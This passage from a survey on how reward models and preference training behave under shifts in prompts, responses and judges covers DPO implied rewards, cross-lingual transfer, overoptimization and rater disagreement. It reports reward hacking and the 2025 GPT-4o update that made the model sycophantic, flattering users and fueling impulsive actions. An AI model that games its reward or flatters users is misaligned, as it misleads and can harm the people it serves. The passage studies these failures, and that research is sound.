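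Results also varied widely around the average. When the source was HelpSteer3 and the target was Anthropic's helpfulness data, anchoring raised the Llama student's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, still far below the 72.6% of a model trained on the target data. With Qwen, it lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of the small teacher.

There is some support for the suspected cause. Le and colleagues froze the representations of Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier on top, using HelpSteer3's original labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, this classifier reached 60.0% with the anchored student and 55.1% with the ordinary one, but on UltraFeedback the difference was under a point. Penalizing changes to the student's parameters instead of its representations worked slightly better than anchoring did on UltraFeedback and clearly worse on Anthropic's data,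 so it isn't obvious what training should preserve.

*RM-OPD* (2026) also finds limited transfer in generative reward models, which produce their verdicts as text. Training with the paper's method in three specialist domains raised a model's accuracy in judging ordinary chat responses from 59.4% to 61.0%. A more standard method, reinforcement learning on a mixture of the domains, reduced accuracy to 58.1%.

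### Explicit and implied rewards

A policy trained with DPO implies a reward, the score $s_\theta(x,y)$, which developers can use to rank responses that nobody has judged. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implied reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. They trained three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or conversations from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and tested them on the other datasets.

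On held-out source data, the explicit reward model and the implied reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. Across the shifted settings, the implied reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. Lin and colleagues also tried to change the prompts and the responses separately. They trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries, then kept UltraFeedback's prompts and replaced its responses. The implied reward did worse than the explicit model in both tests.

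The difference also affected the policy. In iterative DPO, a policy writes several responses to each new prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues ran this with a 2-billion-parameter model and prompts that differed from the reward model's training data. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with explicit rewards and 11.1% with implied ones.

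One proposed explanation was that DPO has a harder task, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where producing a valid route is much harder than recognizing one. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than an explicit reward model, even though the policy couldn't produce a single valid route.

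Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the exact words in the responses. An explicit reward model computes its score from a vector $h_{x,y}$ that summarizes the prompt and the whole response. If only the final scoring layer is trained, one training step on a comparison changes the score of some new response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

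where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair incorrectly, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The new response's score rises if its vector is more aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. The wording matters only through the vectors, which tend to reflect meaning.

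The implied reward is a sum of log-probabilities of individual tokens. The corresponding formula has a term for each pair of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training responses, and the term's sign can depend on whether the two tokens are identical. A training step can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response.

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and implied rewards on a few fixed phrases of agreement and disagreement, with agreement always preferred, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit reward models ranked all of the paraphrased pairs correctly, while the implied rewards ranked about 2% correctly, much worse than guessing.

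They then trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Test comparisons | Explicit reward | Implied reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same test set, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The first two rows support the explanation, but the last shows that explicit rewards don't always transfer better. Razin and colleagues don't know why the implied reward does so well on math and code. Their first row also conflicts with the finding by Lin and colleagues of no gap on source data, so the size of the difference probably depends on how the models were trained. For chat and summarization, the evidence favors an explicit reward model. A developer would have to test both kinds of reward for a change of subject as large as from chat to code.

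### English preferences in other languages

Language is a useful test case because translating a prompt doesn't change the request. It also matters in practice because preference data are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages.

Training on English comparisons can also improve a model's responses in other languages. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, in English only. That training had raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, from 6% to 17% in English, from 3% to 12% in German and from 3% to 14% in Russian.

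Yang and colleagues then used the model's implied reward to create preference data in other languages:

1. They translated 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and had the model write ten responses to each prompt in that prompt's language.
2. They scored each response $y$ as an answer to the *English* prompt, preceded by an instruction to reply in the other language. Calling this combined prompt $x_{\text{en}}$, the score is

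$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha |y|$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length and $\alpha$ sets a penalty for length.

3. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses with the prompt in its own language, trained on these pairs with DPO and an added term that makes the preferred response more likely, and repeated the process with the new model.

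The English prompt keeps part of the input close to the model's preference training data, and the response needs no translation. Both choices seem to matter. After one round, this method improved length-adjusted win rates by 3.2 to 5.5 points across languages. Scoring responses against the translated prompt gave gains ranging from almost nothing in German to 4.1 points in French. Translating the responses into English before scoring made the model worse in every language except English.

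Over two rounds, the average win rate across the five languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. The length-adjusted rate rose less, from 12.3% to 18.2%, and responses became about a third longer despite the length penalty. In a separate run, unadjusted win rates rose from 4% to 14% in Bengali and from 14% to 30% in Thai, but only from 3% to 6% in Swahili.

GPT-4o agreed with 71% of the new labels in English and with 61% to 69% in the other languages. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data averaged 63% agreement on the same pairs, compared with 66% for the new method. With 100 pairs per language, that difference is only weak evidence that the new method is better. Each pair also consisted of the responses that the new method had ranked best and worst, which may have raised its score.

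Reward models generally lose accuracy outside English. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English benchmark for reward models into 23 languages. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for language models acting as judges, and by more than 8% for both explicit reward models and DPO's implied rewards. Scores were generally lower in languages with less training data. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and a Qwen3.6 judge, outperform those in the original study. But *Relic* (2025) finds that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable in Indian languages with little data.

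A translated benchmark can't detect all of the mismatch, because it keeps the labels given to the English originals. Suppose English-speaking judges prefer a breezy email to a professor over a formal one. If both emails are translated into a language where the breezy one is rude, and the label is kept, a reward model is marked correct for choosing the rude email. A perfect score would mean that the model reproduces the English judgments in every language, even where speakers of that language prefer otherwise.

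Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to judge a sample, and they initially agreed with the original labels 84% of the time in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. After revisions, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Some revisions removed bad translations and concepts specific to English. But most disagreements arose when a speaker preferred a helpful but harmful response to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as errors, discussed them with the speakers and updated the labels to match what the safety questions were meant to test. That is reasonable for a safety benchmark, but it makes the final agreement a poor measure of what the speakers preferred. Gureja and colleagues note that some preferences reversed between languages and that their benchmark doesn't test for cultural preferences.

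Yang and colleagues' study has the same limitation, since it uses translated prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, and it leaves cultural differences to future research. Translating English data is still common. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) builds its preference data by translating 3,000 UltraFeedback examples with a GPT-5 model, so GPT-4's ratings of English text are used as the preferences for every language.

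The alternative is to have native speakers judge responses to questions that matter to them. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected native speakers' judgments of 31,700 responses to 3,490 culturally specific questions. Training on a modest amount of this data improved models' handling of such questions more than training on larger sets of generic preference data. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark for testing reward models that covers ten cultures.

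### What held-out accuracy can tell a developer

A reward model's accuracy on held-out source data shows whether it has learned the source judges' preferences on similar prompts, but is very weak evidence of its accuracy on distant targets. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on math comparisons, and the models reached 97% accuracy on held-out math but 51% on chat and code, which is no better than guessing.

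Accuracy on held-out source data also doesn't reliably show which of two reward models will transfer better. Le and colleagues tested a method called SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons for and against each response and the weak model makes the final choice. With Llama models and HelpSteer3 as the source, SEAM scored 58% on held-out source data and ordinary weak-to-strong training scored 76%. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, SEAM scored 63% and ordinary training scored 54%, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse model for that target.

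A small test set from the target is more informative. With 400 target comparisons and an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, small enough to detect a loss like the 12-point one between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The result needs a reference point because the best achievable accuracy varies by target. Llama models trained on the target's own labels reached 73% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 91% on RAIL.

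Losses of this size would affect which responses users see. Le and colleagues used their Llama students to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Without anchoring, the student trained on UltraFeedback picked the best response 54% of the time, and those trained on the other two helpfulness datasets did so about 45% of the time.

Even a reward model that is accurate on the target task doesn't guarantee a good policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only the training prompts and the current policy's own responses, which may be very different from those in a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) advises developers to consider both a reward model's benchmark score and how the model relates to the policy. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks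 were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the other's average score collapsed.

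## Responses written by another model

The responses in a preference dataset usually come from models other than the one a developer is training. The mismatch between the responses and the policy has two parts. The *starting gap* is the difference between the model that wrote the responses and the model that training starts from. The *training gap* is the difference between that starting model and the policy as training changes it. It begins at zero and usually grows, even if the starting model wrote every response in the dataset.

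Researchers call responses *on-policy* if the model being trained wrote them, and *off-policy* if they came from another model or an earlier version of the same one. On-policy data close both gaps at first, but they go out of date as training changes the model.

### Flukes in thinly covered data

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study training on a fixed dataset of responses that the starting model didn't write. They trace two kinds of failure to chance. If a response appears in very few comparisons, one odd judgment can determine whether training makes that response more or less likely.

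In Rashidinejad and Tian's first example, a poor response looks good. The starting model writes each of three possible responses equally often. The dataset covers the best response well but contains only about one comparison involving the worst. If the two responses in that comparison differ by one point in true score, a judge following the Bradley–Terry model still picks the worse one 27% of the time. The worst response has then won its only comparison, and DPO makes it more likely. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and several of its variants can lose more than 0.15 points of true reward this way, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10%. The 10% is the 27% multiplied by a 37% chance that the rare comparison appears exactly once.

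In the second example, the starting model already favors the best response, but the dataset rarely includes it. If that response loses its only comparison, training makes it less likely, and the model ends up worse than it started. If the starting model had written the dataset's responses, its favorite would have appeared often, and one unlucky judgment would have mattered little.

The failure with the poor response depends on how far the final policy is from the data, which combines both gaps. The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this failure, because it keeps the policy close to the starting model, not to the data. If the starting model wrote the responses in the data, staying close to it also keeps the policy close to the data, and some theoretical guarantees for a DPO variant with a stronger penalty assume this. But a policy can stay close to the starting model and still favor responses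 that almost nobody judged when another model wrote the data.

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, gives less weight to flukes. Part of it gradually replaces each label with the preference that the model already implies. For rarely compared pairs, this happens before the label has changed the model much. They tested it on Llama-3-8B models, both with existing responses and with responses sampled from the starting model. Using prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of human judgments, its length-adjusted win rate was 13.0 points higher than DPO's with existing responses and 6.3 points higher with sampled ones. This would fit the method helping most when the starting gap is large, but using UltraFeedback prompts, the improvements were 4.5 and 4.8 points, respectively. The two setups also began from different versions of Llama, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

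### Overoptimization

Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly, including some it overrates. As training continues, more of the policy's responses are unlike anything in the preference data, so the data can't correct the reward model's errors on them. This leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

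*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training against it rewards apologies even when they are unwarranted.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter *gold reward model* to stand in for human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model. The starting policy had written the pairs, so the experiment had a training gap but no starting gap.

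They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, has it write $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. The $a$ term is the initial improvement, and the $b$ term is the growing cost of the reward model's errors. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then declines.

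Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise alone wouldn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. If a reward model's score were the true score plus normally distributed noise, choosing high scores would also favor responses whose noise happened to be positive, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. A reward model that becomes less accurate as responses move away from its training data would produce such a decline.

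Later work found that overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that overoptimization can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

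Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

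$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. The best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses. Picking the best of $m$ responses also costs a KL divergence of about $\log m$. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. A smaller allowance wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

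Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons raise the limit on the gain slowly. Taking $p$ as 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The starting model wrote all of these responses too, so the safe distance may be shorter when another model wrote them.

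Several methods are meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. Off-policy corrected reward modeling reweights the old comparisons, MetaRM adapts the reward model to new, unlabeled responses, and some developers collect new judgments during training.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

*RewardBench 2* measured how mismatch affects a full PPO run by training the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. All the runs used prompts from Tulu 3's preference data. The score reported for each run is its best checkpoint's average on nine tests of ability. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on Tulu 3's preference data scored 60.3.

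They also used each reward model for best-of-16 sampling from the same policy. The last two columns below come from different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu base, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| The same, deliberately made poor | 3 | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 |
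| Tulu base, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8, 67.1 | 58.5, 57.0 | 49.2, 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5, 72.1, 72.6 | 56.4, 55.8, 54.5 | 54.7, 55.7, 56.4 |

Among the nine matched reward models, the benchmark score hardly affected how well the resulting policy performed. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Only the reward models deliberately trained on reversed labels produced clearly worse policies.

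The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but gave the worst PPO results, apart from the deliberately poor models. They raised the policy's score by 1.5 points on average, compared with 6.0 for the matched models. One was trained only on Tulu's preference data, so different data can't explain its result. Tulu and Llama Instruct start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Repeating these runs with a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

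Training the reward model on other prompts did less damage. The two models that learned only from Skywork's data raised the policy's score by 3.7 points on average. Three of the matched models had learned from both Skywork's and Tulu's data, and they produced policies that scored between 59.8 and 60.4, so the Skywork data were not harmful in themselves. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the prompts. But Tulu's preference data also include responses from the policy that PPO was training, so the Skywork-only models were mismatched in their responses as well as their prompts.

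In best-of-16, the Llama-based models were the best at choosing among the starting policy's own responses. Best-of-16 moves the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of only about 1.8, whereas PPO can move it much further. The problem may therefore lie in the responses that the policy begins to write during training, though the study didn't test this. It did find that reward models rank their own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models do, which might lead a policy to write more like another model.

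The evidence is limited, with only five mismatched reward models and one policy, but the practical advice is easy to follow. *RewardBench 2* recommends using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from one's own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Why DPO learns little from unlikely responses

The starting gap affects DPO differently because DPO has no separate reward model. Its loss depends on how much training has changed a response's probability relative to the reference model, not on the probability itself.

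Suppose the reference model's typical answers to a prompt each have a probability of about $10^{-60}$, which is normal for a long text. The preferred answer in the dataset comes from another model and has a probability of $10^{-100}$. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ then makes this answer $10^{20}$ times more likely. Its implied reward is now $0.1 \times \ln(10^{20}) \approx 4.6$, so the model predicts the judge's choice with 99% confidence even if the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed. The weight on this pair in each update falls to about a fiftieth of its initial value, so learning from the pair almost stops. But the answer is still $10^{20}$ times less likely than a typical one, so the model will practically never write it.

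*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that take images as input, describes the extreme case in which the reference model gives a response zero probability, so the model can't learn it through DPO. Real language models give every text some probability, and raising the probability of one response also affects similar ones, so a model can still learn something from off-policy pairs.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula for the policy that minimizes DPO's loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that the two responses in each pair are independent. Then

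$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

DPO starts from the reference model and raises the probability of responses that are more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. If the two groups are almost the same, the ratio of a response's frequency in one group to its frequency in the other is close to 1 everywhere, and there is little to learn. This doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to hold.

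### When off-policy data help

Three studies compared on-policy and off-policy responses for DPO. Each used a single automated judge to label both kinds of data, so judgment shift does not affect the comparison. All the models have 9 billion parameters or fewer.

*CroCo* reports the clearest advantage for on-policy data. It sampled 64 responses to each prompt, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with a much weaker one. It then trained EuroLLM-9B on seven European languages, one at a time and all together. Trained on its own responses, the model improved on its starting score in 10 of these 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. Trained on responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, it gained at most 1.7 points and sometimes got slightly worse.

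The study attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality, but its design doesn't separate the two. Aya-3B is a weaker model than EuroLLM-9B, scoring 48.4 on the Danish tests compared with 65.0. The researchers also sampled aya-3B's responses at a much lower temperature, which makes responses more alike. The advantage of EuroLLM-9B's own responses also varied with the training languages. When it trained on all the languages together, it gained an average of 0.4 points from its own responses and 0.2 from aya-3B's. When it trained on Italian alone, its own responses raised its score by 3.6 points, while aya-3B's lowered it by 0.5.

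Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, find that the answer depends on the model. They trained five models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's original responses or each model's own. PairRM, a small preference model, labeled both sets. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after one round of training. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to the dataset's.

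| Starting model | Before | Dataset's responses | Own responses | Own responses preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Llama-3 was the only model that learned more from its own responses than from the dataset's, and the only one whose own responses were better. A developer can compare the two sets of responses before training, but the comparison doesn't always predict which set will help more. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr wrote responses that PairRM preferred to the dataset's 58% of the time, but the dataset's responses still helped it more in the next round.

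Pan and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on UltraFeedback prompts with responses of varying quality, as rated by a reward model. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response from low quality to the best available raised the length-adjusted win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by only about 3 points. This also fits *CroCo*'s results, since EuroLLM-9B's own responses were probably better than aya-3B's.

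The variety of the responses seems to matter as well as their quality. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. These responses raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 for the dataset's responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early in preference training and high-quality ones later. Pan and colleagues' formula suggests a related explanation, that when one model writes both responses in a pair, the preferred and rejected ones may be too similar for the model in training to learn much from them. Pan and colleagues drew their responses from many models, so they may not have encountered this problem.

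The second round provides better evidence that on-policy data have an advantage of their own. After Zephyr had trained on the dataset's responses, its win rate was 20.8%, still below Llama-3's 24.6%. Yet it gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 8.6 from Llama-3's. Without the adjustment for length, though, both final models had win rates of about 37%.

Mixing responses from other models with the model's own may work better than using either kind alone. Pan and colleagues kept high-quality preferred responses from other models and made 10% of the data on-policy by adding rejected responses from the model itself, which raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With low-quality preferred responses, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The model's own rejected responses are ones it would write, so making them less likely changes its behavior directly, but the preferred responses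 still have to be better than what it already writes.

In theory, repeating the process with new responses should help further. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with enough comparisons in each round, every update gives the next round better coverage. It also proves that learning only from the starting model's responses can require exponentially more data. But *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training is limited by what the model already produces. Phi-2's own responses were poor, and its win rate fell after training on them.

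*CroCo* also tested continuous sampling, in which the model writes new responses throughout training. On Danish tasks, this left EuroLLM-9B within 0.2 points of its starting score, while training on a fixed set of its own responses raised the score by about 0.6. The researchers suspect a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's biases. The result is tentative because they tested only one language and sampled only 16 responses per prompt. Still, sampling new responses doesn't update the reward model that labels them, so overoptimization remains possible.

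## Judgments made by other people, by experts or by AI

A developer can detect prompt shift and response shift without collecting any judgments, by comparing the source's prompts and responses with some from the target task. This comparison doesn't detect judgment shift, because two tasks can have identical prompts and responses but opposite preferences.

In the canning example, suppose that hobbyists pick the simpler answer 70% of the time and food-safety inspectors pick it 10% of the time. If $w_g$ is the share of judgments that come from group $g$, and $\omega_g$ is how often that group picks the simpler answer, the overall rate is

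$$\omega = \sum_g w_g\,\omega_g$$

In a source with 80% hobbyists, the simpler answer wins 58% of comparisons. In a target with equal numbers of each group, it wins only 40%, so a reward model trained on the source ranks this pair incorrectly for the target. The source data alone can't reveal this error, because the same 58% would appear if both groups picked the simpler answer 58% of the time, and the target rate would then be 58% too. More source comparisons would only make the 58% estimate more precise.

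If the developer knew who made each judgment, they could estimate the two groups' rates separately and calculate the 40%. Researchers have tested this kind of reweighting on a shift from American to Indian judgments. It works only if the source includes some inspectors and they judge as the target's inspectors would. Otherwise, the developer needs judgments from the target. The developer also needs these when an AI model is the judge, as GPT-4 is for UltraFeedback, because more GPT-4 ratings can't show where people would disagree with GPT-4.

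### How much the pool matters

The rater profiles in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* let researchers study such differences. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each one on a slider, which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected the most disagreement.

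Because participants chose their own prompts, a difference in ratings can reflect the topic as well as the person rating. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did, and US participants asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked for groups of prompts with the same meaning. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within such groups. However, the responses still varied within a group, because participants saw different selections of models.

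Model rankings also changed with the pool of participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings.

The researchers then tested how much it matters who chooses. They repeatedly drew a small group of people, found the model that the group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. In the US sample, models chosen by 100 men suited the population less well than models chosen by a representative group of 100. Models chosen by 100 white participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by a representative group but left non-white participants worse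 off, so an average over the whole population can hide a loss for a minority. No model pleased everyone, and even the most popular one came first only 45% of the time when participants rated it alongside three others.

These results come from choosing among finished models, so they don't show how much a model would change if developers trained it on one group's comparisons. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence about training. Ali and colleagues showed that the demographic makeup of a rater pool can change the behavior a model learns.

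Chua and colleagues also point out that a comparison must have a winner even when a judge would accept both responses. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians rate responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people rating the same three responses to each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support.

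That figure is less informative than it looks, because participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated. If those acceptances had been distributed at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. But two pools of raters can still prefer different responses while finding both acceptable, and the mismatch between them then matters less than their comparisons suggest.

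### Experts who differ on principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree when they judge a task that requires specialist knowledge. They wrote 90 prompts describing mental health problems of varying severity and collected responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists had detailed written standards for each score and had practiced together for 90 minutes.

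Agreement was still poor. The measure was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The gap was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, but statistically significant.

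The psychiatrists agreed least on how well a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. When another psychiatrist gave a response a 4, the first almost always gave it a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both had understood the question but applied different standards, so averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a rating of 3 that neither would have given.

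The psychiatrists' broader priorities also differed. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third emphasized the user's cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more practice wouldn't remove the disagreement, or would remove it only by pressuring the experts to conform.

Some of this disagreement would matter less for training on comparisons. If one judge gives every response two points fewer than another, both still rank the responses in the same order. The intraclass correlation that the researchers used counts such differences in strictness as disagreement, so agreement on comparisons might have been higher. But strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement. One psychiatrist's ratings of empathy and of clarity about the AI's limits were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were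 nearly uncorrelated (0.05). Judges who differ this much in how they relate the two qualities will sometimes rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders.

The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the US, so it can't show how common such disagreement is. Still, their disagreement shows that requiring expertise may not be enough to define a target. A reward model trained on the first psychiatrist's judgments could be mismatched for a clinic run by the third.

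### Ratings from users

A company with a popular chatbot can collect ratings from its own users, but their judgments can be the wrong ones to train on. This can happen even though the users write the target prompts, rate responses from the company's current models, and are the people it wants to serve.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one example, an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

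The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model.

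In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This suggests that judgments can shift even within one group of people. Someone may enjoy an agreeable answer now and later wish that the model had objected. A thumbs-up records only the first judgment, as does a trial that relies on immediate reactions.

The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test that removed only the new reward.

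### Preferences stated in the prompt

Developers can avoid some judgment shift by having users state what they want. If a prompt asks for a short, formal answer, that preference is part of $x$, and judges with different tastes can agree on which response fits. The reward model then has to score responses against the stated preference instead of a fixed standard of quality.

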